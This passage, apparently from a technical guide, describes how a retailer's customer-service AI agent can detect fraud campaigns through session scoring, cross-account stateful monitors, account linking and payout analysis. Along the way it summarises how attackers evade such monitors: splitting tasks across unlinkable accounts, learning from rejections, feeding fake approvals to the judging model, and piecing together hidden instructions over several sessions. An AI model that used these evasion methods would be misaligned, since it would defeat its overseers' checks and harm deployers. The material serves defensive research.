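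A step-up check is an extra proof of identity or intent that the deployer asks for only when the risk looks high. It lets a customer do more without waiting. A customer whose first order has gone missing could confirm a code sent to the phone number on that order, and the agent could then pass the case to a member of staff. The code must never go to a number supplied in the conversation, because that would repeat the mistake that exposed Instagram accounts. The check should also cost an attacker more than the action it unlocks is likely to earn. A ten-cent phone check is enough to allow another session worth nine cents, but not to release a $60 refund.

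The retailer should also be able to lower an account's trust level. McConvey (2026), in *Kyckr, Signicat data show limits of one-time identity checks*, reports on vendors' research showing that fraud in the UK is shifting towards logins and transactions. A check at sign-up doesn't stop a thief who takes over the account years later. If someone logs in to an established account from a new device and asks to change its email address, the retailer can return the account to the lowest level until the owner confirms the request through a contact method already on file.

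A customer's new personal agent may trigger the same check because it may connect from an unfamiliar device. The customer can approve the agent once, and it can then use the account at its usual level. The retailer should still ask the customer to confirm changes to an email address or password, since an attacker who gains control of the agent would otherwise have all the trust the customer has earned.

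## Matching related conversations across accounts

The content of sessions may still reveal a campaign that an attacker has spread over hundreds of accounts, because a program that learns from its attempts tends to reuse the stories that came closest to working. A deployer can score each session for suspicion and then compare sessions from different accounts, since several scores that are each too low to act on can together be strong evidence.

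### Scoring a single session

The cheapest method is to search the customer's messages for suspicious phrases. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, gives a formula for this that needs no language model. Each phrase belongs to a category with its own weight. Telling the agent to take on a new role has a weight of 0.5, planting an instruction for later 0.4, and claiming that someone has authorised an exception 0.3. A message's score is the sum of the weights it triggers, up to 1. The session's score is

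session score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages with a match + 0.15 × (categories matched − 1) + bonuses

The software adds 0.2 to a session's score if its message scores keep rising and 0.7 if the customer keeps sending nearly the same message. It blocks the session when the score reaches 0.7.

If a customer sends four messages that each tell the agent to take on a new role, the session scores 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, and the software blocks it. A plain average would stay at 0.5 however many of these messages the customer sent. If the only match is a claim of authorisation in the last of four messages, the score is 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.41, and the session continues.

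The formula caught 90.8% of 588 attack conversations and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless ones. But Corll had assembled nearly all the attacks artificially, from known attack sentences that fell into the formula's own categories. On two other collections, one of them made up of social engineering, the formula caught nothing because the attackers used ordinary language, as most refund stories do. The formula could also block an honest customer who mentions a manager's approval in every message, since 0.3 + 0.45 is 0.75.

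Banks look for fraud mainly in what customers do, and Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*, apply the same approach to agents. Before each tool call, their software calculates 42 numbers in five groups:

- the current message, such as its length and any suspicious keywords
- the session so far, such as retries and refused actions
- the tool that the agent is about to use
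- the surrounding material, such as untrusted text or sensitive files
- the trajectory, such as whether each action is riskier than the last.

A set of small decision trees combines these numbers into a risk score. The software allows the action if the score is below a lower threshold and blocks it if the score is above an upper one. For scores in between, it can restrict the agent's tools or ask for confirmation.

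Yu and colleagues tested the detector on 2,400 simulated sessions, half of them attacks. It stopped 92% of the attacks before they did harm and took 4.6 milliseconds per check, compared with about 43 for detectors that used a language model to represent the text. The trajectory numbers mattered most, and removing them in a separate comparison reduced the share of attacks stopped from 94% to 76%. But the researchers designed several of these numbers around the attack patterns they simulated, so real attackers would probably evade the detector more often. Precision was 90% and recall 66%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 7% if harmful and harmless checks were equally common. At that rate, the example retailer would get 1,400 false alarms a day if it checked each session once.

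A detector can also separate attacks from harmless sessions well but flag the attacks at the wrong time. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) ran 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. Most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of the attacks that split a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, at a false-positive rate of no more than 10%. But the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the goal in only 14% to 50% of these attacks. Nearly all the other flags came too early.

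Many monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent refused the harmful request. These flags are errors if the monitor is meant to block sessions, but they help find campaigns, because most of an attacker's attempts end in refusal. The benchmark scores each transcript separately, so it doesn't measure how well a monitor matches sessions across accounts.

### From one account's history to a shared store

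The idea of comparing requests with earlier ones comes from research on image recognition. Attackers there try to make the software mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. Finding a change that works usually takes thousands of queries, each a small variation on earlier ones.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector for sequences of similar image queries from one account. A neural network converts each image into 256 numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers. The detector measures the average distance between a new query and the 50 closest earlier ones from the same account. If the distance is below a threshold, it flags the query, and the operator bans the account, either at once or after a random delay. The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger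 it.

One attack needed an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 flags. The detector can't flag anything until it has stored 50 queries, and it clears the store after each flag, so 288 is almost the maximum. At the retailer's price of 50 cents per account, replacing the account after every flag would cost the attacker about $144 for a single altered image. When the queries were disguised, for example by rotating or brightening the images, the detector still raised at least 100 flags per attack on average.

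This detector would not help the retailer, whose attacker uses each account for only ten sessions. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) addresses that problem by comparing each query with a single store shared by all accounts. The system rounds an image's pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping pieces and calculates a short code for each piece. It keeps 50 codes per image and rejects a new image that shares too many codes with any earlier one. A 2020 version of the paper reported that the system often detected attacks after a handful of queries, while the attacks needed several thousand to succeed.

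Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that each rejection or ban from this defence helps an attacker work out how different the next query must be to avoid a match. Using this information raised the attacks' success rate from nearly zero to almost 100% against four defences, including Blacklight and the detector of Chen and colleagues. A deployer should therefore avoid refusing a request in a way that reveals a match.

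There is also a limit to how well similarity can separate attackers from everyone else. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived an upper bound on detection. Let M be the average distance between two genuine queries, and f the chance that the detector wrongly matches them. Let c, which is at least 1, measure how unevenly the detector's conversion into numbers stretches distances. Then

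detection rate ≤ probability that the attacker's change is smaller than c × M ÷ (1 − f)

Reducing false alarms lowers this limit, and so does a small M. This is a problem for customer service, where genuine requests resemble one another far more than randomly collected photographs do.

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, developed a way to distinguish some harmless repetition from attacks. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, whereas a security camera may submit hundreds of nearly identical pictures regardless of the answers. Their system collects groups of at least 15 similar queries, then tests statistically whether the classifier's confidence in its first answer changes from query to query in a pattern or only at random.

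On a large set of photographs, this system caught nearly all the attack queries with a false-positive rate of 6%. With its default settings, Blacklight caught 91% with a false-positive rate of 42%. After the researchers tuned Blacklight, it had no false positives but caught only 54%. The paper gives two inconsistent definitions of its false-positive rate, but the improvement is large under either.

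### Harmful requests split into harmless questions

An attacker who uses a language model doesn't have to send similar requests. They can split a dangerous task into questions that each look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested whether a monitor could recognise such questions in biology and computer security. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. A standard filter that judged each question alone scored 0.60, and training it on similar attacks raised the score to 0.76.

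The researchers then gave the monitor a memory for each user. Keeping only the most recent questions worked badly, because an attacker could push the harmful ones out by asking many innocent ones. Their improved version kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious questions, however old, and had a language model read them together. This raised AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a small one. Innocent filler questions still reduced precision considerably, because a genuine user's 30 most suspicious questions can look bad too. The method also depends on the attacker continuing to use the same account.

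### A monitor that reads across accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) removed that assumption. They first built an attack in which one model plans a hacking task and gives small, ordinary-looking pieces of it to agents in separate accounts. At modest false-positive rates, a stateless monitor caught this attack only about 20% of the time, though it caught practically every attack that split the task within a single conversation.

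Their defence is a stateful monitor that processes each request as it arrives:

1. A small language model reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. Another model converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. The software compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster, or group of similar requests. If the nearest centre is close enough, the request joins that cluster and the centre shifts slightly. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
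4. The cluster stores the request with its score, keeping only one copy of exact duplicates.
5. The software escalates the request if its own score is high, or if the cluster holds enough suspicious requests. For this second test, k earlier requests must exceed a minimum score, and the k highest scores must add up to more than a threshold.
6. A language model reads an escalated request next to the most suspicious ones in its cluster, which may come from many accounts, and allows or refuses it.

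The retailer could use a simplified version of this for refunds. Suppose it escalates any session that scores at least 0.7, and any cluster in which five sessions score above 0.3 and add up to more than 2.0. Five new accounts then ask for refunds on lamps that supposedly arrived broken:

| Session | Customer's story | Score | Total for the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threw the lamp away, has no photo | 0.40 | 0.40 |
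| 2 | Says a phone agent promised a refund | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Has no photo, was promised a refund on Sunday | 0.45 | 1.20 |
| 4 | Was promised a refund by phone, cut a hand on the glass | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 5 | Has no photo, was promised a refund by phone on Sunday | 0.50 | 2.10 |

Each session scores well below 0.7, but the fifth brings the total above 2.0. The language model then reads all five and flags the repeated promise. If the retailer's phone line is closed on Sundays, code can confirm that at least two of the stories are false. The retailer can hold the fifth refund and recheck the other four.

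Keeping only one copy of exact duplicates could hide a campaign that replays a working message word for word, so the retailer should also record how many accounts sent each message.

### Cost and speed

Comparing every request with all earlier ones would be slow on a busy service. With M clusters and d numbers in each embedding, the cost of one request is roughly

cost = scoring + (d × M + M × log M) + q × C

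The middle part covers comparing the request with the cluster centres and sorting the results. C is the cost of having a language model read across accounts, and q is 1 if the request escalates and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the retailer has 500 clusters and uses embeddings of 1,000 numbers. Comparing a session with every cluster takes about 500,000 multiplications, whereas comparing it with all 600,000 sessions from the previous 30 days would take 600 million. If 1% of the 25,000 sessions on the day of the attack escalate and each reading costs two cents, the readings cost $5. The first scores would cost $25 at a tenth of a cent each, because every session needs one.

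In tests by Brown and colleagues, about 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the stateless monitor, and the rest had to wait for the second language model. A delay of a few seconds matters little for an unusual refund request, and the retailer can let order tracking continue in the meantime.

### How many campaigns it caught

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks in harmless traffic, mainly from coding agents and web chats, and repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests.

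| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the stateful monitor caught 65.8% of campaigns, compared with 55% for the best stateless one at the same false-positive rate, a difference of only about five campaigns out of 50. At a looser setting, the stateful monitor caught 85% of campaigns and refused 4.3% of harmless conversations, while the stateless one refused 9% when it caught as many.

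The researchers report that the advantage persists but narrows as the volume of harmless traffic becomes very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the tests with less traffic compare different false-positive rates. A narrowing would make sense, though, because more traffic puts more mildly suspicious but genuine requests into each cluster. The threshold then has to rise, while the attacker's contribution stays the same.

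The stateful monitor also caught campaigns earlier. In the researchers' measure of the slowest cases, the attacker took 25.4 harmful steps before detection instead of 37.2. They counted each missed campaign at its full length, so part of this gain comes from missing fewer campaigns.

Refusing one request does little against a refund campaign, because an attacker with 5,000 sessions can continue with the others, though it might interrupt a hacking task that needs every request to succeed. Once the retailer has found a suspicious cluster, it needs to apply that finding to later sessions in that cluster. But a false-positive rate of 1.47% would affect 294 of its 20,000 genuine sessions a day, too many to block without further evidence.

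### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor. They made over 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user identities. They could see the suspicion scores and the cluster assigned to each request, which a real attacker would mostly have to guess.

The researchers found that changing file names or vocabulary could scatter one campaign across several neighbouring clusters, none of which collected enough evidence. They therefore had the monitor consult a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest. The monitor also raised false alarms because ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long. The final version removes duplicates and shows the second model only the stored requests that score highest for suspicion.

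In the exercise, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to do. Attackers kept reusing variants of the same message even after switching accounts. Refusals became more likely as related material built up in other sessions, whereas more material from the same conversation stopped helping after the first few thousand tokens. This supports comparing conversations across accounts even when each attack fits in one session.

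Some attackers targeted the second model by filling their messages with fake approvals and monitor results. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82%. A deployer can reduce the damage from the attacks that get through by letting the second model flag a request as suspicious but never approve a refund that the code would reject.

The exercise helped shape the final design, so its results are not an independent test of it. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still disguise the pieces and complete part of a task.

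### When honest customers send the same message

This method is harder to use in customer service, where a fraudulent refund request has the same subject as a genuine one. The attacks in the tests were all hacking tasks, so their subject alone set them apart from much of the other traffic. Hundreds of honest customers may write "my parcel never arrived" on the same day, and personal AI agents may phrase their requests almost identically.

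Comparing each session with thousands of others also raises the chance of an accidental match. Suppose two unrelated genuine sessions at the retailer have a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching. A session compared with 20,000 others would match two of them on average, and about 86% of sessions would match at least one, so a single match is almost no evidence that two sessions are related.

Counting suspicious sessions in a cluster works better, but the retailer has to know what is normal for that cluster. Suppose the cluster for broken items usually gets 40 genuine sessions a day, and 5% of genuine sessions score above 0.3, which counts as mildly suspicious. The cluster will then average two mildly suspicious sessions a day, and will have five or more by chance on about one day in 19. If a lorry accident brings 200 genuine complaints in a day, the average rises to ten, and the cluster will almost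 certainly reach five.

The share of sessions that are suspicious is a better guide than the number. On the day of the lorry accident, the share stays at about 5%. Suppose an attacker runs 20 sessions in the same cluster on an otherwise normal day, and half of them score above 0.3. The cluster then has 12 mildly suspicious sessions out of 60, or 20%, which would practically never happen by chance. Checking the cluster can therefore reveal a campaign too small to show up in the retailer's total number of flags. The attacker could avoid detection this way by spreading the 20 sessions over ten different stories, but would then need ten stories that work.

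The retailer can compare only the requests that the agent refused. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates among refused requests as a strong sign of repeated attempts. They are weaker evidence in a shop, where many honest customers miss the same return deadline. An unusual detail that several customers share, such as the promise made on a Sunday, is better evidence than a common complaint.

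Changes in the stories over time may reveal even more. If the agent asks one customer for a photo and the next new account holder with the same story offers one immediately, the second may have learned from the first. Lee and colleagues tested this idea on images. A support agent has no equivalent of their classifier's confidence, so the retailer would have to track which reasons for refusal each new session anticipates. Honest customers can also learn from one another, for example from online advice about getting a refund.

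Some campaigns have no repeated story to detect, because the attacker asks for something different in each session. *Magnet* (2026) describes a detector that keeps track of what an attacker has obtained. A language model reads the agent's replies in each session and marks which capabilities on a list they provided. The detector then combines the marks from all the attacker's sessions. A retailer could use the same method to track what has been revealed from each customer record, regardless of who asked. If one session reveals a postcode and another the last four digits of a card, the retailer can raise an alarm before a third session reveals the remaining details.

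Writing style could connect conversations even when the stories told in them differ. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports 98% accuracy in identifying which of six language models was used in a conversation. It also describes a method for telling whether two conversations involve the same agent, meaning the same model with the same hidden instructions. Such a match would be weak evidence for the retailer, because thousands of honest customers may use the same personal agent.

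The retailer should test the whole system on its own traffic before relying on it. It can insert simulated campaigns into a month of past sessions, including a week with a delivery problem, and run both a stateless and a stateful monitor on the combined data. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar comparison by having the same language model judge each session alone and then read the full log. If the stateless monitor already catches every attack, reading across sessions isn't worth the extra cost.

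## Linking accounts to one attacker, and the limits of doing so

A language model can rewrite a refund story for a fraction of a cent, but it can't produce another working payment card or a new address for parcels. Fraud teams therefore link accounts by what they share, such as cards, devices, delivery points and times of activity. These links are evidence that two accounts or sessions belong to the same party, even when their stories have nothing in common. But linking also connects colleagues and families, and it fails if an attacker's accounts share nothing the deployer can see.

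### Building an account graph

An account graph represents each account as a point and each shared detail as a link between two points. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) describes one used by a large payment platform. Liu separates hard links, such as a shared card, phone number or identity document, from soft links, such as a shared device, browser cookie or network address. Accounts joined by a hard link usually have one owner, while a soft link may be a coincidence.

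Suppose seven accounts, A to G, contacted the example retailer's agent this month and share these details:

| Accounts | What they share | Weight of the link |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Payment card | Hard link |
| B and C | Device | 3 |
| C and D | Parcel locker (2), opened within the same ten minutes (1) | 3 |
| D, E, F and G | An office's network address | 1 for each pair |

The retailer can find the suspicious group in four steps:

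1. Merge accounts that have a hard link. A and B become one unit, AB.
2. Add up the soft links between each pair of units. AB–C and C–D each have a weight of 3, and the six pairs at the office have a weight of 1.
3. Remove links with a weight below 2. AB, C and D stay connected, while E, F and G each stand alone. Without this step, all seven accounts would form one group.
4. Score each group by what its members did. Here AB, C and D all asked for goodwill refunds. If 2% of genuine customers do so in a month, three unrelated customers would all do so about once in 125,000 times.

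The last figure overstates the case, because members of one family may all complain about the same late parcel. The score is more useful for deciding which groups a person should look at first.

Merging reduced the 25 million accounts on Liu's platform to 7.7 million units. Software then placed units with similar connections close together and looked for dense clusters. Liu reports that this found about twice as many of the known fraudulent accounts as hard links alone, and says the precision was high but gives no figure.

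Another score for a group is its cohesion, the share of its members' link weight that stays inside the group. *PromoGuardian* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured this at Meituan, a Chinese shopping platform where organised groups abused discounts. When users were linked by taking part in the same promotion, fraudulent groups had an average cohesion of 0.89 and normal groups 0.32. When users were linked by shop, the averages were 0.90 and 0.85, because ordinary neighbours also use the same shop. In the retailer's example, before any links are removed, AB, C and D have a cohesion of 0.80 and the three office workers 0.67. Cohesion alone would therefore give the retailer little reason to treat the two groups differently.

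### Accounts that act together

Timing can link accounts that otherwise share little. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, a system that ran at Facebook and Instagram. It records who acted, when, and one fixed object, such as the network address the action came from or the page it targeted. Two actions match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The similarity of two accounts is then

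similarity = matching actions ÷ (actions of the first + actions of the second − matching actions)

If two accounts each open ten sessions from the same network address in a week, and six of those sessions match, the accounts share 6 of 14 distinct sessions, so their similarity is 43%. SynchroTrap links every pair above a threshold and treats each connected set of accounts as a group. Facebook's security team kept only groups of more than about 200 accounts, because nearly all the accounts in them turned out to be malicious.

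In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook staff checked random samples of these accounts and judged over 99% of those sampled to be malicious. Where Facebook already had other detectors, those detectors had missed at least 70% of the accounts SynchroTrap found.

The example retailer's attacker has 500 accounts, more than the minimum of 200, but a campaign of 20 sessions a day would fall far below it. To catch a campaign that small, a shop would need a much lower minimum and should expect more false alarms as a result.

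An attacker can also spread the accounts' activity over more hours or more network addresses, but the time and money this takes slow the attacker down. Cao and colleagues derived an upper limit on how many accounts could act on one object without detection, however many the attacker controls. For one-hour windows over a week, that limit is a 50-digit number, so it offers no practical protection.

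SybilRank, an earlier system, looks for accounts that lack links to genuine people. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, assumed that fake accounts make few friendships with real users. It works as follows:

1. Staff check a few accounts in each community and assign trust to the genuine ones.
2. The software splits each account's trust equally among its friends, then repeats this with the new totals.
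3. It stops after a small number of rounds, before much trust has crossed the few friendships that lead to fake accounts.
4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts.

The researchers tried SybilRank on the 11 million accounts of Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network. About 90% of the 200,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, compared with 5% of the accounts that users had reported. They estimated that staff could find 180,000 fakes in about 570 hours instead of 10,300. Higher up the ranking, the share of fakes fell to about 50% and then 10%, because some fake accounts had befriended many real people. A successor, Íntegro, also predicts which real users are likely victims. Boshmaf (2016) reports that it achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti.

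A shop has no friendships to analyse, but it could adapt the idea by starting from customers with long purchase histories and extending some trust to new accounts that share their home address. That would mainly help families, whose accounts might otherwise look like a group of linked attackers.

### Following the money

Attackers can create thousands of accounts, but they need somewhere to receive the money. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) argues that a fraud group can't combine large scale, low cost and many separate places to receive its gains. Accounts get cheaper in bulk, but each merchant, driver or bank account that can receive money has to pass identity checks and takes separate effort to obtain. Large campaigns therefore tend to send their gains through a few destinations.

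He and Loh work at Grab, a South-East Asian platform for rides and payments. Their method starts with a weak signal, a detail that is common among fraudsters but also occurs among genuine customers. It then looks for destinations where the signal is unusually frequent:

smoothed share = (s + M × p) ÷ (t + M)

score = (smoothed share − p) ÷ √(p × (1 − p) ÷ t)

Here s is the number of transactions with the signal at one destination, t is the total number of transactions there, p is the share of all transactions that have the signal, and M is the average number of transactions per destination.

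Suppose the retailer's parcel lockers receive 100 orders a month on average, and 5% of all orders come from new accounts. One locker receives 100 orders, 60 of them from new accounts. Its smoothed share is (60 + 5) ÷ 200, or 32.5%, and its score is 12.6. A second locker receives only two orders, both from new accounts. Its smoothed share is 6.9% and its score is 0.1, so the smoothing prevents a false alarm based on two orders.

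Customers at a locker have things in common, so a score of 12.6 can occur without an attack, though it would be extremely unlikely if they were unrelated. For example, a locker beside a university may have many new customers every September. At Grab, scores reached about 30 when no attack was under way, so He and Loh recommend a threshold of 40. The retailer would have to set its own threshold using scores from months with no known attack.

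In one attack on Grab, fake passengers used discount codes to pay for trips with colluding drivers. Flagging everyone who used a discount code would have been right only 16% of the time. Flagging only those who rode with high-scoring drivers raised precision to 91% and still caught more than 99% of the known fraudsters. A stricter score threshold of 40 raised precision to 94% but caught about 90% of them. On the sampled day, that left staff with 59 drivers to review instead of more than 20,000 passengers.

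This method has less data to use against a refund campaign, because the retailer's code returns money to the original payment method and ten successful refunds a day involve at most ten cards. Refused requests are more useful, because each one also refers to an order and therefore to a card and a delivery point. The retailer should count them even though no money moved. He and Loh expect their method to work less well where money can leave through lightly checked channels, such as some cryptocurrency services. It also can't find an attacker who wants the agent's hidden instructions, because stealing them requires no payout.

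### When a shared network joins innocent customers

If 50 people in one office shop at the retailer, their shared network address produces 1,225 links between their accounts, one for each pair. An attacker who runs ten accounts from one device produces only 45. A program that looks for densely connected groups could easily find the office first. If one of the attacker's accounts then connects through the office's guest Wi-Fi, the program may put all 50 employees in the attacker's group.

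The retailer can reduce this problem by dividing a link's weight by the number of other accounts that share the detail. Each pair in the office then gets 1/49, and no employee's links from that address add up to more than one. The retailer can also ignore very crowded addresses, such as those Cao and colleagues found at Facebook with more than 100,000 users a day. Both remedies make an attacker on a busy network somewhat harder to detect, so the retailer still needs other kinds of links.

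Most of the errors that Li and colleagues examined at Meituan also involved innocent customers. Their system, PromoGuardian, links users through eight details, including location, shop, delivery and coupon. Over a week in production, it flagged about 37,500 users a day with 93% precision, measured against the company's own risk rules. In a separate test, each of the ten largest groups of wrongly flagged users had bought from a shop where real fraud was taking place. Of these users, 92% had bought the same popular products as the fraudsters, and 79% had made fewer than five purchases.

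PromoGuardian's link weighting may have contributed to these errors. It divides the number of times two users appear together by the larger of their individual totals, then reduces the result if that total is small. With the default setting, a link between two people who each appear once, on the same day at the same shop, still gets 73% of the maximum weight. A shop that copies the method should discount single coincidences much more heavily.

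Before acting against a customer, Meituan also considers how often they have bought and how much they have spent. Only 479 of the 8,431 wrongly flagged users rated as medium risk or higher under those rules. The retailer could likewise treat group membership as a reason to check a request, and base the decision on the evidence for that request.

Linking accounts can also miss attackers who use only a few. At Meituan, 85% of the missed fraudsters belonged to groups of fewer than ten. An attacker with a handful of accounts can look much like a family, so stricter rules meant to catch the attacker will also affect families.

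### Labels that arrive too late

A detector that learns from past fraud needs labels, which are records of which cases were fraudulent. For card payments, a common source is the chargeback, a payment the bank reverses after the cardholder disputes it. He and Loh say that reliable fraud labels take weeks to months to arrive and never cover every case. If the retailer's labels take 45 days, a model it trains today has learned almost nothing from the past month, and the one-day attack in the example would end well before its labels arrived.

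Missing labels can also make a good detector look bad. In a second attack on Grab, criminals used stolen cards to top up accounts. Police had confirmed only a few hundred of the accounts as fraudulent, and measured against that list, the detector's precision was 17%. When staff reviewed flagged accounts that weren't on the list, the estimate rose to at least 87%. A model trained on the police list would have learned to treat most of those fraudsters as genuine customers.

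A goodwill refund produces no chargeback, because the attacker receives the money and has no reason to dispute it. The retailer has to create its own labels, for example by checking ten of its 40 daily goodwill refunds against courier and phone records. It should also check some refused requests, because an attacker's 4,990 failed attempts hold most of the evidence but cause no loss that would prompt an investigation.

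Companies can identify attackers' devices sooner if they share fraud records. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a store that converts each device's details into a keyed hash, a code that only holders of a secret key can calculate. For each hash, the store counts the transactions later confirmed as fraudulent or legitimate. Several banks can use the same store without exchanging customer data. In a simulation that divided one data set among several institutions, sharing gave the same benefit as one institution holding all the history. The simulation used only labels that would have been available at the time. One institution still has to confirm the first fraud before the others can benefit.

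SynchroTrap and the methods of Liu and of He and Loh avoid this delay because they can find groups without labels. The retailer still needs some confirmed cases to measure how often these methods are wrong.

### Why identical logs can hide different attackers

All these methods depend on the attacker's accounts sharing something observable. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what a service can do when the accounts share nothing observable. As in the previous section, the attacker splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, but here genuine users make the same requests and the attacker combines the answers elsewhere.

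The argument depends on the difference between a visible group and an access coalition. A visible group is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they come from one account. An access coalition is the person or group that receives a set of answers and can combine them. The two can differ, since one attacker may use three accounts that the service can't connect, and one company account may serve 50 employees who never compare answers.

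Three unconnected accounts might each ask an ordinary programming question. The questions could come from three students, in which case no harm follows, or from one attacker who combines the answers. If the service's logs are identical in both cases, a defence that uses only those logs has to make the same decisions in both. A better language model can't solve this, because it would be working from the same logs.

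Sun and colleagues then calculated the best that any such defence could achieve. They gave it the full history of requests and exact knowledge of what each request provides. Suppose the attacker makes one attempt, and at each step the defence can't tell the attacker's request from D genuine ones. If it blocks B genuine requests on average, then

lowest possible attack success rate = 1 − B ÷ D

With 20 genuine lookalikes, a defence that blocks an average of five of them still lets the attacker succeed 75% of the time. It would have to block all 20 to stop the attack with certainty. With several tasks to protect, D is the number of lookalikes at each task's least requested step, added across all the tasks.

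Defence works much better if genuine users return in recognisable groups while the attacker always appears as somebody new, because the service can then allow familiar groups and block unfamiliar ones. In the researchers' data, this stopped every one-attempt attack while blocking about 0.8% of comparable genuine requests. When every genuine user also looked new, that share was 17.5%.

Retries remove this advantage. Let β be the share of genuine requests that the service blocks, R the number of tries allowed at each step, and d the share it would have to block to stop every one-attempt attack. The lowest possible success rate becomes

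1 − β ÷ (d × (R − (R − 1) × β))

or zero if the result is negative. With d at 0.8% and β at 1%, the attacker never succeeds with one try, but succeeds 37% of the time with two and 92% with 16. At any fixed low rate of false blocks, success approaches certainty as the number of tries grows. To stop a persistent attacker, the service has to keep blocking the same kind of request, and genuine users who make that request keep hitting the block too.

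This result depends on counting every blocked request. Sun and colleagues also considered counting a genuine user as harmed only if every try fails, and by that measure retries don't worsen the trade-off. A shop may care more about customers who never get help than about those who have to ask twice. For such a shop, the limit is less severe than the result suggests.

### The experiment with 91 tasks

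To test the theory, Sun and colleagues built 91 programming tasks in computer security and ran them in an isolated environment. They collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces of functionality, along with ordinary unrelated requests. A defence could block no more than 1% of the matched benign requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones.

None of the ten policies they tested was both effective and within those limits. One of the ten was a baseline with no defence, and another had exact information about what each request provided. The table shows some of the results when the attacker made one attempt:

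| Policy | Attack success rate | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Monitor that groups similar requests across accounts | 100% | 0% |
| Model that judges a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Exact record of all answers, across all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
| Exact record, separate for each visible group | 100% | 0% |

The second policy adapts the cross-account monitor described in the previous section. Unlike in the monitor's original test, genuine users here wanted the same things as the attacker, which is closer to a shop where genuine customers and attackers both ask for refunds.

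When genuine users were easy to recognise, some defences did well against a single attempt. A simple text classifier held attack success to 8.75%, but one retry raised it to 98.75%. An attacking program that learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked each request succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that never changed its approach. The service learns much less from the same decisions, because a block doesn't show whether it stopped an attacker or a genuine user.

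The measured results for particular monitors are weaker evidence than the proof. The tasks and benign requests were synthetic, and four of the monitors used language models that read only the first 400 characters of a request. In the matched benign requests, an introduction usually filled those 400 characters before the question began. Other monitors might perform better, but the limit on what can be learned from logs would still apply to them.

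### How far the limit reaches a refund attack

Sun and colleagues list several kinds of evidence that their proof excludes, including trusted outcomes, records of what tools did, payments and reliable identity. A refund attack leaves most of these kinds of evidence in the deployer's own systems.

The retailer loses $60 when its code pays an undeserved refund, whoever receives it. It can therefore check whether the refund is justified, which is often easier than finding out who is behind the account. Suppose five accounts report that their lamps arrived broken. The conversations may be identical whether the accounts belong to five honest customers or one attacker, but only the honest customers can send back five broken lamps, so the retailer can wait for the lamps before it pays.

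The retailer also has more time, because it can hold a refund for a day, while an AI service can't take back an answer once the user has it. Liu's platform processes new links every four hours, and SynchroTrap's weekly analysis took about 15 hours. Either could finish before the refund went out, so evidence from an attacker's later sessions could still stop an earlier refund.

A limit on attempts per order also makes retries harder to get, because the attacker has to buy something to get more.

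The proof does apply to goodwill refunds for complaints that no record can settle, such as a rude courier. If an attacker uses separate orders, cards and devices, the retailer may be unable to tell those complaints from honest ones. It then has to rely on the cost of the orders and its daily stop on goodwill refunds.

The limit is most serious when the attacker wants information. An attacker who pieces together the agent's hidden instructions from several sessions, or collects answers to copy its model, combines the results outside the deployer's systems. No refund or missing goods will appear in the deployer's records.

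### What linkage costs in privacy

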